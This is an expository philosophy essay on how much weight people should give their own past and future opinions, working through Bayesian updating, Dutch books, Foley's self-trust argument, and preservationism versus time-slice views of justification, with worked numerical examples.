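# Trusting one's own past and future beliefs

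## Degrees of belief and how they change with evidence

Epistemology, the part of philosophy that deals with knowledge and justified belief, usually asks what people should believe given their evidence. Some of its questions are about a person's own past or future opinions, and these come up in ordinary situations. For example, a structural engineer might remember with certainty that she concluded several years ago that a bridge design was unsafe, but have forgotten the calculations and no longer have her notes. Or a man might worry a little that common infections will become untreatable within twenty years, and expect to be more worried next year.

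The engineer has to decide how much weight to give her old conclusion now that she no longer has the reasons for it. She could treat it like a colleague's report, hold it as firmly as if she still had the calculations, or drop it until she has redone them. The man has to decide whether to adopt now the opinion he expects to hold next year. If he really thinks he will be more worried then, it seems odd to wait. Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, groups such cases with ordinary disagreement. In Foley's view, people whose current opinions conflict with their own past or future ones face the same issue of whom to trust as people who disagree with somebody else. Foley considers the issue from the perspective of someone who wants accurate and comprehensive beliefs now. For that purpose, it is irrelevant that the engineer would look foolish if she reversed herself.

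Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from Bayesian epistemology, which studies how strongly people should believe things and how new evidence should change that.

### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The engineer may once have had a credence of 0.95 that the design was unsafe. One way to link credences to behaviour is through the prices people put on bets. In an example from the philosopher Alan Hájek, a credence of 1/2 in heads corresponds to valuing a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. The link is loose because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* points out, someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may be very confident of a claim and still refuse a cheap bet on it.

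Most Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability. No credence may fall below 0, and the credences in a complete list of mutually exclusive possibilities must add up to 1. The credence in any claim must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true, so the credences in a claim and its negation must also add up to 1.

A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. For a claim A given evidence E, it is the probability of A and E together divided by the probability of E:

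Cr(A | E) = Cr(A and E) / Cr(E)

Conditionalization is the rule that, on learning E and nothing more, one's new credence in A should equal one's old credence in A on the supposition that E is true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry's account, credence in every possibility that E rules out drops to zero, and the remaining credences grow by a common factor until they again add up to 1. The factor is the same for all of them because learning E gives no reason to favour one possibility in which E is true over another. A person who was twice as confident in one such possibility as in another should therefore remain twice as confident in it.

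The words "and nothing more" matter in practice, because someone who hears news from a friend also learns that the friend chose to mention it.

### A medical test

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.30 that a patient has a disease. A test for it is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it. Before the result arrives, the doctor can divide her credence among four possibilities. She assigns 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 to the patient being sick and testing positive, 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 to being healthy and testing positive, 0.03 to being sick and testing negative, and 0.56 to being healthy and testing negative.

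| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Healthy | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

If the result is positive, she strikes out the negative column and rescales what remains. Her credence that the patient is sick becomes 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66. If the result is negative, it becomes 0.03 / 0.59, or about 0.05. The same calculation in symbols is Bayes' theorem:

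Cr(sick | positive) = Cr(positive | sick) × Cr(sick) / Cr(positive)

Even after a positive result, the patient has about a one in three chance of being healthy, because the doctor initially thought the patient was more likely to be healthy than sick, and a fifth of healthy people also test positive.

The expected value of an uncertain quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a 0.30 chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $30. Likewise, a person's expected future credence is the weighted average of the credences they might come to have. For the doctor it is 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05, which comes to 0.30, her initial credence. The 0.66 is 0.27 / 0.41 and the 0.05 is 0.03 / 0.59, so multiplying them by 0.41 and 0.59 gives back 0.27 and 0.03, the top row of the table, which had to add up to 0.30. The same cancellation occurs for a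 good test or a bad one and for any number of possible results, provided that exactly one of them will occur and that the doctor will conditionalize on it.

So the doctor knows that her degree of belief is about to change, and that it will probably fall, since the chance of a negative result is 59%. But a negative result would lower it by only about 0.25, while a positive result would raise it by about 0.36. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out.

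A martingale is a sequence of numbers whose expected next value, at every step, equals its present value. A gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets is the standard example. The credence of someone who keeps conditionalizing is also a martingale, provided the expectation is calculated with that person's own credences. Suppose the doctor orders a second test with the same error rates, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Her credence would be about 0.90 after two positives, about 0.19 after one of each, and less than 0.01 after two negatives. The chances of these outcomes are about 0.27, 0.28 and 0.45, so the weighted average is again 0.30.

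The man who expects to worry more does not necessarily conflict with this. Say his credence in untreatable infections is 0.20. He thinks it 90% likely that a year of ordinary bad news will raise it to 0.22, and 10% likely that a breakthrough in drug research will lower it to 0.02. His expected future credence is then 0.198 + 0.002 = 0.20, so he has nothing to correct, although he will very probably be more worried next year. There is a puzzle only if his expected future credence is above 0.20. In that case, his situation differs from the doctor's. Perhaps his present credences are incoherent, or he expects something other than conditionalizing on evidence to change them.

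Evidence is often less clear than a printed result. If the test strip is smudged and the doctor is only 0.8 confident that it shows a positive, she cannot conditionalize on the result, because she is not certain of it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which keeps her two conditional credences and averages them, weighted by her new credence in each result: 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.54. Neither rule has a step for forgetting. Under conditionalization, a credence that has reached 1 stays at 1, so the rule does not cover the engineer, who was once certain of the figures in her calculation and now cannot recall them.

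### Experts and defeaters

A person can also learn from what other people think. Philosophers call a source an "expert" for someone who would adopt its credence on learning what it is, a usage that Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, credits to Haim Gaifman. A weather forecaster is an expert for someone who hears "70% chance of rain" and then has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Objective chance can also be an expert, since someone who knows only that a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.6 in heads. But someone who has already seen how the coin landed should ignore the 0.6. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, from 1984, treats one's own future self as an expert.

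A defeater is information that removes or weakens the support a belief would otherwise have. Kelp gives everyday examples in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. A fan has tickets for tonight's show, has checked the date several times, and then hears that the band has cancelled. A detective has fingerprints, DNA and a motive, and then finds that the suspect has an ironclad alibi. In both cases the new information is a reason to think the belief false, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to distrust the source of the belief. For example, someone sees a surface that looks red and then learns that a red light is shining on it. The surface may well be red, but its look no longer shows that it is. Defeaters can also be misleading. On the majority view, which Kelp shares, the fan loses the justification for expecting a show even if the notice of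 cancellation went out by mistake.

For the engineer, a rebutting defeater might be a competent new analysis that finds the bridge design safe. An undercutting defeater might be the discovery that she had been using the wrong table of steel strengths that month. Forgetting differs from both. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that people can lose a justification simply by forgetting, whereas in defeat the original ground remains but no longer justifies the belief. Philosophers dispute whether the engineer, who has forgotten her grounds but encountered no defeater, has lost her justification.

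### Dutch books

The best-known argument that credences should obey the laws of probability goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 and is based on bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that together guarantee the agent a loss. The simplest kind involves one claim, A, and an agent whose credences in A and in not-A add up to more than 1, such as 0.75 and 0.30. If credences set fair prices, the agent will pay $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true, and $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is false. The agent spends $105 and gets back $100 whether or not A is true, for a certain loss of $5.

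| | A is true | A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, bought for $75 | +$25 | −$75 |
| Ticket on not-A, bought for $30 | −$30 | +$70 |
| Net result | −$5 | −$5 |

The bookmaker who sells the tickets needs to know only the agent's credences, and nothing about A. If the two credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker could profit in the same way by buying the tickets from the agent instead. In general, some such set of bets exists whenever a person's credences break the laws of probability. No such set exists if the credences obey those laws and there are suitable limits on the kinds of bet that count.

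Philosophers dispute whether this makes the agent irrational, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* covers much of the dispute. The agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker who knows her credences. The mere possibility of a sure loss also proves little, because a bookmaker who took the other side of both bets would give her a sure gain of $5. Hájek, who raised this last objection, also repaired the argument by assuming that agents should accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. People with coherent credences will then accept a sure gain too, so the possibility of one no longer favours incoherence.

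Many defenders reply that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency already in the agent's thinking, and that the loss of money is beside the point. They trace this reading to Ramsey. The two tickets together are worth exactly $100 whatever happens, and the agent values them at $105. This argument is better, but Brian Hedden has pointed out a gap in it. Calling the $75 ticket fair means weighting the $25 gain by 0.75 and the $75 loss by 0.25. The agent's credence in not-A, however, is 0.30. With that weight on the loss, the ticket has an expected value of −$3.75, and an agent who calculated this way would turn it down. The argument therefore assumes that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is part of what it was supposed to show.

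The same conclusion follows without any appeal to betting. We can measure the inaccuracy of a pair of credences by squaring the distance of each from the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adding the squares. The agent's credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A score 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if it is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275, which add up to 1, score 0.15125 and 1.05125, so they are slightly closer to the truth in both cases.

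The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Dutch books concludes that, given idealizing assumptions about how credences bear on choices, the argument exposes a defect in how the agent evaluates her options, though this defect need not amount to irrationality all things considered. The argument can support little more than that, and it doesn't show how to correct the defect. The agent with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 learns that at least one of them has to change, but she would need to go back to the evidence about A to find out which.

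### Ideal reasoners and fallible ones

Some violations of the laws of probability look perfectly sensible. For example, someone may have no idea whether a mathematical statement is provable when in fact it is. The laws of probability, as philosophers usually state them, require a credence of 1 in every logical truth. A credence of 0.5 would expose her to a Dutch book, even though it fits what she knows. The laws also require credences to be as exact as real numbers and perfectly consistent with one another, a standard nobody meets. In *Close Enough?*, an interview from Washington University in St. Louis, the philosopher Julia Staffel mentions psychologists' finding that people systematically break the laws of probability when they reason under uncertainty.

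One response is to distinguish two uses of "ought". "Credences ought to fit together" can describe a reasoner who has no limits and makes no mistakes, or it can advise a particular person on what to do next. The description can be true while the advice is bad, for instance when hunting down every inconsistency would take a lifetime. In Briggs's analogy, angels never apologize for past mistakes because they have made none, but people who lack the virtues of angels would be unwise to adopt that policy.

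The ideal still has some use for people who cannot reach it. In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Staffel (2018) argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and guide action better, so it is worth getting closer to the ideal. But this does not settle how to respond to a particular shortfall, and both of the opening cases are shortfalls. An ideal reasoner with a perfect memory would still have the bridge calculations, so the engineer's question would never come up. An ideal reasoner who was sure of staying ideal would never expect, on average, to become more worried. When the man notices that he does expect it, he learns that something is wrong. He does not yet know whether he is too calm today or will be too easily alarmed next year, and the two errors need different corrections.

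## Whether one's earlier opinions count as evidence now

Foley (2001), in *Past Opinion and Current Opinion*, a chapter of the book on intellectual trust, describes someone who knows less about how she reached her earlier opinions than the engineer, who at least remembers making her lost calculations. In her attic she finds a diary that she last wrote in five years ago. It has a long list of propositions she believed at the time. She still believes many of them, but others surprise her because she had forgotten ever believing them. The diary doesn't show why she held these opinions or what conditions she formed them in. The diary problem, as Foley calls it, is whether the list gives her any reason to change her mind about anything today.

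A list of one's earlier opinions may still count as evidence now, even without the reasons behind them. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, observes that people mostly remember the conclusions they drew from their evidence and forget the evidence itself. Christensen believes that India has more people than the United States, but can't remember whether this came from a parent, a newspaper or a school lesson. Anyone who discarded every belief of this sort would lose most of what they had learned.

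But some beliefs were never based on anything the person learned. Christensen also imagines believing on a whim that an unborn child will be a girl, without having seen an ultrasound and with no family history of daughters. Having held that belief is no reason to go on holding it. A diary entry could record a belief like the one about India or like the one about the baby, and the diary's owner can't tell which from the entry alone.

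### Foley's argument from self-trust

In *The Importance of Intellectual Self-Trust*, the opening chapter of a 2001 book, Foley proposes that people can draw on the trust they have in their present opinions to decide how far to trust other people and their own past and future selves.

Nobody can prove, without arguing in a circle, that their own faculties are reliable. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, gives the example of Descartes, who relied on God's goodness to guarantee whatever he perceived clearly and distinctly, and relied on clear and distinct perception to prove that a good God exists. Other proofs have a similar problem, because anyone following a proof must rely on their sense of what follows from what and on their short-term memory of the earlier steps. Foley concludes that people have to begin with some trust they cannot back up. On Foley's account,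 a belief is rational if it would survive one's own most severe criticism. A brain in a vat could meet this standard and still be wrong about almost everything.

Fricker finds Foley's explanation of why people may initially trust their faculties rather thin, and adds that if people cannot form any beliefs without using their faculties, they cannot be obliged not to use them.

In the diary case, the argument is that the owner formed her present opinions with the help of earlier ones, including opinions she held five years ago. She would use the earlier opinions she still holds to criticize the diary's entries. She also formed the old opinions with much the same eyes, memory and habits of reasoning she has now, in broadly similar surroundings. If those earlier opinions were worthless as a group, her present ones would be suspect too. So she risks inconsistency if she trusts her present opinions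 in general and gives the earlier ones no credit.

Foley calls this conclusion the credibility thesis. Gelfert (2005), in a review in *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, notes that Foley uses the same structure for other people, past selves and future selves. For other people, the shared influences include parents, teachers and a common culture.

The same question arises about future opinions. Foley (2001), in *Future Opinion and Current Opinion*, compares the problem with that of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' songs would give him desires he did not approve of, and had himself tied to the mast. A person might likewise know that she will believe something in a year and have to decide what to make of this now. In an earlier paper that Christensen discusses, Foley imagines a machine that predicts one's future beliefs, when one has no particular reason to think those beliefs reliable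 or unreliable. He argues that these beliefs deserve some trust because one's current opinions and faculties will have produced them. This does not settle whether one should adopt now a credence one expects to have later, which is the much stronger demand of van Fraassen's Reflection principle.

Earlier opinions can easily lose their credibility as evidence. If the diary's owner learns that she wrote it during a fever, she has reason to distrust every opinion listed in it. If she learns only that she was reading a dishonest newspaper at the time, she has reason to distrust just the entries about politics.

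Foley also insists that the argument depends on facts that might have been otherwise. Vorobej (2006), in *Defeasibility, Trust, and the Priority Thesis*, infers that it is logically possible to trust oneself but not other people without inconsistency, although Foley thinks the pressure to trust them is "extremely difficult" to avoid in practice. The same is true of past selves. Suppose a man spent his twenties in a cult, left it, and has since rebuilt his opinions from other sources. When he wrote his old diary, he had different surroundings and different habits of reasoning, and few of his present opinions derive from the opinions in it. He can dismiss those old opinions without casting doubt on himself. Most people can't say this about themselves five years ago, but that is because of how most people's lives go, not because the nature of belief guarantees it.

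### How much the similarity shows

The philosopher David Owens objected that people have to learn Foley's premise about similarity. In the case of other people, they would learn it from the social and biological sciences, and so from other people's word. Stoneham (2003), in *Memory and Knowledge*, a series of blog posts, replies that Foley's argument can aim just to show that trusting oneself and nobody else is an unstable position. It need not give anyone an independent starting point from which to approve of trusting others.

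A similar objection applies to the diary, since its owner knows what she was like five years ago mainly through memory. Stoneham's reply seems to work at least as well here. Everyone's present opinions depend partly on the past, so nobody can decide from a neutral position whether to count earlier opinions as evidence. The argument won't reassure someone who already doubts her memory, but it does show that her doubt extends to her present beliefs.

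Stoneham raises a different problem about lists of a stranger's beliefs, and it is harder to answer. Foley's self-trust covers opinions that would survive self-criticism, but people also have passing hunches, which Foley compares to whims, and a list does not show which are which. So the diary's owner can trust her earlier self's considered opinions and still have little reason to trust any given entry. The engineer has more reason to trust her earlier opinion, because she remembers that she reached it by calculation.

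Fricker objects that people can rely on their eyes and memory without ever having considered whether these are reliable. Foley's charge of inconsistency seems to require an opinion on this, because merely using one's own faculties does not commit one to a general claim that also covers other people's. Fricker also thinks that the comparison with oneself is mostly unnecessary, since in ordinary life people learn that a particular dentist or mechanic is good at a particular thing, and this is enough reason to trust them on it. Her rule is to accept someone's word where one has evidence of their expertise, and to give up a firm opinion of one's own where one has evidence that their expertise is greater.

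Fricker is writing about other people, and her criticism applies only partly to past selves. It counts against Foley's appeal to likeness. The other half of his argument, that present opinions grew out of past ones, does not depend on any analogy. A woman who relies today on a conclusion she reached at university is relying on her earlier self, whether or not she has ever compared that self with her present one. But this half of the argument supports only a general trust in the past. For a particular entry, such as one about the number of species of trout, Fricker seems right that what matters is how good the earlier self was on that subject.

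Similarity to one's earlier self does not establish how reliable that self's opinions were. Gelfert objects that Foley relies heavily on similarity without saying enough about which similarities matter. Two versions of a person can have the same brain and upbringing but differ greatly in how much they know about trout. An engineer may have been better at steel design when she did it every day than she is now, after several years in management. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, counts past and future selves among one's advisors and separates two questions: how good an advisor's judgment is, and how to use the advisor's opinion once one has settled that. Elga offers no general answer to the first question, since the answer varies from subject to subject. At most, similarity suggests starting with the assumption that one's earlier self was about as good a judge as one's present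 self, then adjusting for known differences.

### When the diary contradicts a present belief

Foley thinks a person's earlier opinion gives her a reason to believe something mainly when she has no opinion on the matter now. Under his "priority thesis", if she now disagrees with the earlier opinion, her present one defeats the reason it would have given her. He makes an exception, the "special reason thesis", for cases where she has grounds to think her earlier self was in a better position to judge, such as when the opinion is about a town she lived in then and has not visited since.

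The priority thesis is stronger than the claim that a present opinion usually outweighs a past one. Vorobej connects the thesis with the annulment of reasons. An annulled reason has no effect at all, whereas an outweighed reason still has some effect and can combine with others. On Foley's view, if the diary's owner disagrees with it and has no special reason to defer to it, she should be exactly as confident after reading it as she was before.

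Foley's defence, which Christensen quotes from the earlier paper on future opinion, is that conflict removes the presumption that the other self is reliable about the matter in dispute, and that only the present self is there to settle the conflict. Christensen accepts that people must settle such conflicts from their present perspective, but denies that this obliges them to favour their present belief. Foley already lets people set aside a present belief to defer to a future self whom they consider more reliable. If they can do that, they can also set one aside to treat both selves equally. Foley even allows that the other self's opinion counts for something when there is a special reason to think the two selves equally reliable. Christensen sees no ground for withholding the same treatment when there is no special reason either way.

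To test whether a belief deserves extra credit for being one's own, Christensen imagines a "belief-downloader". An amateur with a serious interest in fish meets a professional ichthyologist at a party. The device scans both their brains, finds a proposition about fish on which they disagree, and replaces the amateur's belief with the professional's. The amateur doesn't know which belief will be replaced, and so has no evidence against any particular one. It still seems reasonable to switch the device on. It would be unreasonable to use it with someone who knows less about fish, and it seems not to matter with an equal. If one's own beliefs deserved extra credit, the amateur should have something to lose in the exchange with an equal.

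One problem with the example is that, after using the device, the amateur might remember having recently believed the opposite, which would be evidence against the new belief. Christensen concedes this but thinks that the first reaction, while one is thinking only about fish, still counts. The general conclusion is a principle of "epistemic impartiality": when people decide what to believe, they should not give any of their present opinions special status just because it is theirs.

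Elga reaches a similar view by a different argument. Two friends who consider each other equally good judges watch a horse race and disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably stay 70% confident of being right, then the disagreement alone would be some evidence of being the better judge, which Elga considers absurd. Suppose, similarly, that 40 entries in the diary contradict the owner's present opinions, and that she began by thinking her past and present selves equally likely to be right where they differ. If she favours her present self with 70% confidence each time, she will expect her present self to be right in about 28 of the 40 cases and her past self in only 12, and so conclude, without checking any of the entries, that her judgment has improved a great deal.

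So the priority thesis is hard to defend as a general rule. Present opinions often deserve more weight than past ones, but for ordinary reasons, such as the diary owner's having had five more years to learn things. Her present view already takes account of the old one and its support if she changed her mind after reading a new study, but not if she merely drifted, or forgot the subject and later picked up a different opinion in conversation. She may not remember which of these happened. Christensen even suspects that people's confidence in their own tendency to improve is a reason to favour a future opinion over a present one, the reverse of Foley's priority.

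Sometimes the later judgment is the suspect one. Someone decides in the morning not to drink at a party, but at ten in the evening thinks a drink would be a good idea. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) suggests that it can be rational to stick to such a resolution because one disagrees with one's past judgment, and that the disagreement might even defeat the new judgment. Foley could treat this as a case for the special reason thesis, since the person was less tempted in the morning. But the example makes simply preferring one's present judgment look even less attractive.

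### Calculating the weight of a remembered verdict

A track record can determine how much weight to give an old opinion, even if similarity doesn't. Suppose the diary's owner knows that, among claims of a certain kind, her earlier self judged 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones to be true. She now finds one such claim in the diary, has no other information about it, and would otherwise consider it as likely to be true as false.

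The calculation is the same as for the doctor's test, but it is quicker with odds. One multiplies the odds before by the ratio of the two rates:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the verdict if true / chance of the verdict if false)

Here the odds are 1 × 0.80 / 0.30, or 8 to 3, so her credence in the claim should be 8 / 11, or about 73%.

As with the doctor's test, the answer depends on the starting odds as well as on the two rates. The same entry raises her credence to only about 23% if she would otherwise have given the claim a 10% chance, and to about 96% if she would otherwise have given it 90%. An opinion formed on a whim, like the belief about the baby, would have been equally likely whether the claim was true or false, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves her credence unchanged.

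The same arithmetic shows how much the priority thesis can affect a person's credence. Suppose the owner investigates the claim afresh today, with the same error rates as before, and judges it false. That verdict alone gives odds of 0.20 to 0.70, or 2 to 7, and a credence of about 22%. If the old verdict also counts, and the errors behind the two verdicts are independent, the odds become 8/3 × 2/7, or 16 to 21, and her credence is about 43%. Foley could accept the second figure for someone who knows these rates, because a known record of equal reliability is a special reason. He and Christensen disagree about someone who merely has no reason to think that either self was more reliable. Christensen would have her move towards the old opinion, and Foley would have her keep her current one.

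However, Foley's own premise makes the assumption of independence doubtful. If the owner reasoned five years ago much as she does now, she probably tends to make the same mistakes. Suppose both verdicts are "true". With independent errors, the odds would be 64 to 9, a credence of about 88%. If her present self simply repeats whatever errors her past self made, the second verdict adds nothing and her credence stays at 73%. Her similarity to her past self is therefore a reason to give the old opinion some credit, but also a reason not to count it at full weight when it agrees with her present one.

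### Finding the original evidence again

Suppose the owner later finds the papers on which she based one of the entries. It would be a mistake to keep the 73% and add the papers as new evidence, because they are already part of the reason the entry counted as evidence.

We can show how large the mistake can be by specifying how her earlier self arrived at those rates. Suppose the papers favour a claim 75% of the time when it is true and 12.5% of the time when it is false. Whenever they favoured a claim, she judged it true. When they did not, she misread them one time in five and judged it true anyway. These figures produce the 80% and 30% above. For 1,600 claims, half of them true, the results are as follows.

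| Papers and earlier verdict | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable, judged true | 600 | 100 |
| Unfavourable, judged true by mistake | 40 | 140 |
| Unfavourable, judged false | 160 | 560 |
| Total | 800 | 800 |

If she knows only that she judged the claim true, she could be in either of the first two rows. The odds are 640 to 240, which is 8 to 3 again. If she finds the papers and they are favourable, only the first row remains, so the odds are 6 to 1 and her credence should be about 86%. If she multiplied the old 8 to 3 by the 6 to 1 that the papers support, she would get 16 to 1, or about 94%. She would have counted the papers twice, once directly and once through the verdict she based on them.

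If the papers are unfavourable, she learns that her earlier self misread them. The odds are then 40 to 140, and her credence falls to about 22%. Her credence would be the same if she had found these papers without knowing of any verdict, since the second and third rows together give odds of 200 to 700.

Philosophers say that evidence "screens off" a judgment based on it if the judgment makes no further difference once the evidence is known. Weatherson (2010), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, illustrates screening off with a detective. Fingerprints at the scene of a crime are evidence of guilt because they show that the suspect was there. Once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints make no further difference. Weatherson applies the idea to a puzzle about people's judgments of their own evidence. Such a judgment seems to be evidence for its conclusion, but counting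 it along with the original evidence seems to be double counting.

The attic example avoids the puzzle by assuming that the owner reads the papers perfectly the second time. If she might misread them again, her old verdict still has some value as a second opinion on what they show. Lasonen Aarnio says in a talk on the subject that few people would deny that a good reasoner's confidence is evidence when one doesn't know what it was based on. It is less clear what that confidence adds for someone who has the same evidence.

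With the figures above, the earlier opinion can add a little. Suppose the owner rereads the papers, with the same one-in-five chance of mistaking unfavourable papers for favourable ones, independently of her first reading. If she again judges them favourable, the odds are 608 to 128, a credence of about 83%, up from the 73% that one reading supports. No number of rereadings could take her above 86%, because the papers support no more than that even when she reads them correctly. Treating the two readings as if each had its own evidence would give the 88% from before, which is too high. If the engineer finds her notes, she should let them replace her old conclusion and use the conclusion only to check whether she has understood them.

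### Errors in a long chain of reasoning

People also depend on their earlier opinions over much shorter periods. By the tenth line of a calculation, the engineer is relying on her memory of having got the first nine right. If each step has a 98% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

So she should be only about 82% confident that no step failed, even though she was 98% confident of each step as she took it. At the same reliability, her confidence would fall to about 50% after 34 steps and 13% after 100.

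Her credence in the conclusion should be higher than the 82% chance that no step failed, because a faulty calculation can still reach the right answer. If faulty calculations of this kind led to the right verdict half the time, her credence that the bridge design was unsafe should be about 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.5, or 91%. She may have been 95% confident at the time, which would have been slightly too high unless she had other evidence. To be 95% confident that none of ten steps had failed, she would need each step to be about 99.5% reliable.

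The assumption of independence matters less here than one might expect, because the chance of a flawless calculation lies between 80% and 98% however the errors are related. Errors often occur together, for instance when several steps use the same wrong table. If they always occur together, so that either every step is wrong or none is, the chance is 98%. If no two errors ever occur in the same calculation, the ten 2% risks add up to 20% and the chance is 80%.

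Checking the work helps a lot. If the engineer rechecks each step and corrects nine slips in ten, the risk of error at each step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the chance that all ten steps are correct rises to about 98%. But this assumes that the second check catches the slips. If she uses the same wrong table again, she will probably find no error.

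## Whether a belief stays justified after its reasons are forgotten

Many beliefs cannot be rechecked as the engineer's calculation can, and the people who hold them cannot even say what kind of source they came from. In *Internalism Exposed* (1999), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes a woman, Sally, who read in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is healthy. A year later she still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has seen no other evidence for or against it. In a second version, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid she had no good reason to trust, and has also forgotten the source.

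Sally's state of mind today may be exactly the same in both versions. Goldman still thinks her belief is justified if it came from the newspaper and unjustified if it came from the tabloid. This is a historical view, on which past events can directly affect whether a belief is justified now. On the time-slice view, what one should believe at a time depends directly only on one's state at that time, so Sally is equally justified in both versions.

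If Sally remembered reading the *Times*, the past would matter through a memory she still has. Both sides accept that the past can matter in this indirect way. They disagree about whether past evidence can still matter when only the belief remains.

### Preservationism

The most popular historical view is preservationism. As Frise (2016) states it in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, a belief that was justified when formed stays justified as long as the person keeps it in memory, unless there is a defeater. Frise describes this as an orthodoxy that nobody had challenged in over forty years.

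Preservationism explains why people can be justified in believing things they aren't thinking about, and things whose source they have forgotten. Frise, for example, believes that fainting goats exist but can't remember how he learned about them. The view also seems to avoid implying that people can make a belief justified by forgetting the evidence against it. Suppose a man believes that his neighbour is a thief, despite a solid alibi, and then forgets the alibi. It would be odd if this made his belief justified. Preservationism doesn't have this consequence, because his belief was never justified.

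However, preservationism gives one way for a remembered belief to be justified and leaves open whether there are others, so it does not imply that Sally's belief is unjustified if it came from the tabloid. Two theories that lead to preservationism disagree about this case. On Goldman's own theory, reliabilism, a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that produced or kept it. A good memory mostly returns true beliefs when true beliefs went in, but it can't improve a belief that came from a bad source. Epistemic conservatives hold that believing something gives a person some justification for continuing to believe it. On their theory, Sally may keep her belief in both versions of the case until she has a reason to doubt it.

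Goldman also warned that rejecting preservationism would mean "the epistemic slate is wiped clean" after each moment (quoted in Frise 2026, *Justifying Memory*). The fact that a belief was justified a second ago would not help justify it now. People would need fresh justification for everything they believe, and Goldman thought they would rarely have it.

Defenders of the time-slice view reply that people have more to draw on in the present than Goldman allows. When someone asks Sally about broccoli, she seems to remember that it is healthy, and this apparent memory may be enough to justify her belief. While she is thinking about something else, she is still disposed to remember it if asked. The philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argue that such dispositions can justify the beliefs people have stored in memory. On their account, justification depends only on a person's present state,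 but nearly all the beliefs that were justified a moment ago are still justified now.

This seems to answer the warning, though not every time-slice view can give this answer. Frise adopts a stricter view, on which only what a person is mentally accessing now can justify anything. Beliefs someone is not thinking about would then be unjustified. Frise avoids the sceptical conclusion by suggesting that people have far fewer beliefs than they suppose, and perhaps no stored ones, which is close to the result Goldman warned about.

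### Two diners and one tip

Thomas Kelly rejects preservationism but thinks that some historical view must be right. As Frise recounts, Kelly imagines two diners who each plan to calculate a 20% tip by working out 10% of the bill and doubling it. The first diner's bill is $15.50, so she gets $1.55 and then $3.10. The second diner's bill is $13.50, so she should get $1.35 and then $2.70, but she makes a serious mistake and also arrives at $3.10. At that moment, each forgets what her bill was.

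The two diners are now alike in every relevant psychological respect. Kelly thinks only the first is justified in believing that $3.10 is 20% of her bill, because she reasoned correctly from something she was justified in believing. The example extends the dispute from beliefs that people keep to beliefs they are still forming, since a person may forget the first step of even a two-step calculation before finishing it.

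Kelly doesn't say what the diners experience when they finish the sum, and Frise points out that this matters a great deal. If the answer strikes each of them as correct, or each seems to remember working it out properly, then each has some support for it now. If neither has any such impression, each simply finds the figure $3.10 in her head, and it is no longer obvious that even the first diner should trust it.

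Another problem is that the second diner's belief is false as well as badly formed, which may influence people's reactions to the case. We can remove this difference by giving her the $15.50 bill too and having her make two mistakes that cancel out. She takes 10% to be $1.65, then wrongly doubles that to get $3.10. Her belief is now true, but only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Her lack of knowledge may be most of what seems wrong with her position. A time-slice theorist can agree that she lacks knowledge and still hold that she has as much reason as the first diner to put down $3.10.

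Frise adds that when the second diner forgot the bill, she lost her only reason to doubt the answer. If she shouldn't believe it, she can't believe the correct figure instead, because she has no way to work it out. If she should suspend judgment, it seems the first diner should too, since she has nothing more to go on. Suppose both know that they get sums like this right 95% of the time. A credence of 0.95 then seems right for both. The first diner can't justify a higher credence by saying she was careful this time, because she has no way of telling that she was.

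### Whether the past can matter if the future does not

Frise's book also contains a new argument for the time-slice view. It starts from the absurdity of futurism, Frise's name for the view that facts about the future can directly help justify what someone believes now. If a man will learn tomorrow that a friend is moving to Peru, that gives him no justification for believing it today. When Frise asked the audience at an epistemology conference whether anyone accepted futurism, one philosopher in forty raised a hand.

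Frise then argues that if one kind of fact matters for justification and another does not, something must explain the difference. But Frise finds nothing about the past and the future that explains why only the past should matter. If this is right, the past does not directly matter either, which leaves only the present.

Kelly's diners illustrate the argument. When they pick up their bills, one is about to reason well and the other badly. Nobody thinks the first diner's future reasoning already justifies her in believing that the tip is $3.10. Frise asks why that reasoning should justify her just after she finishes it if it could not do so just before she began.

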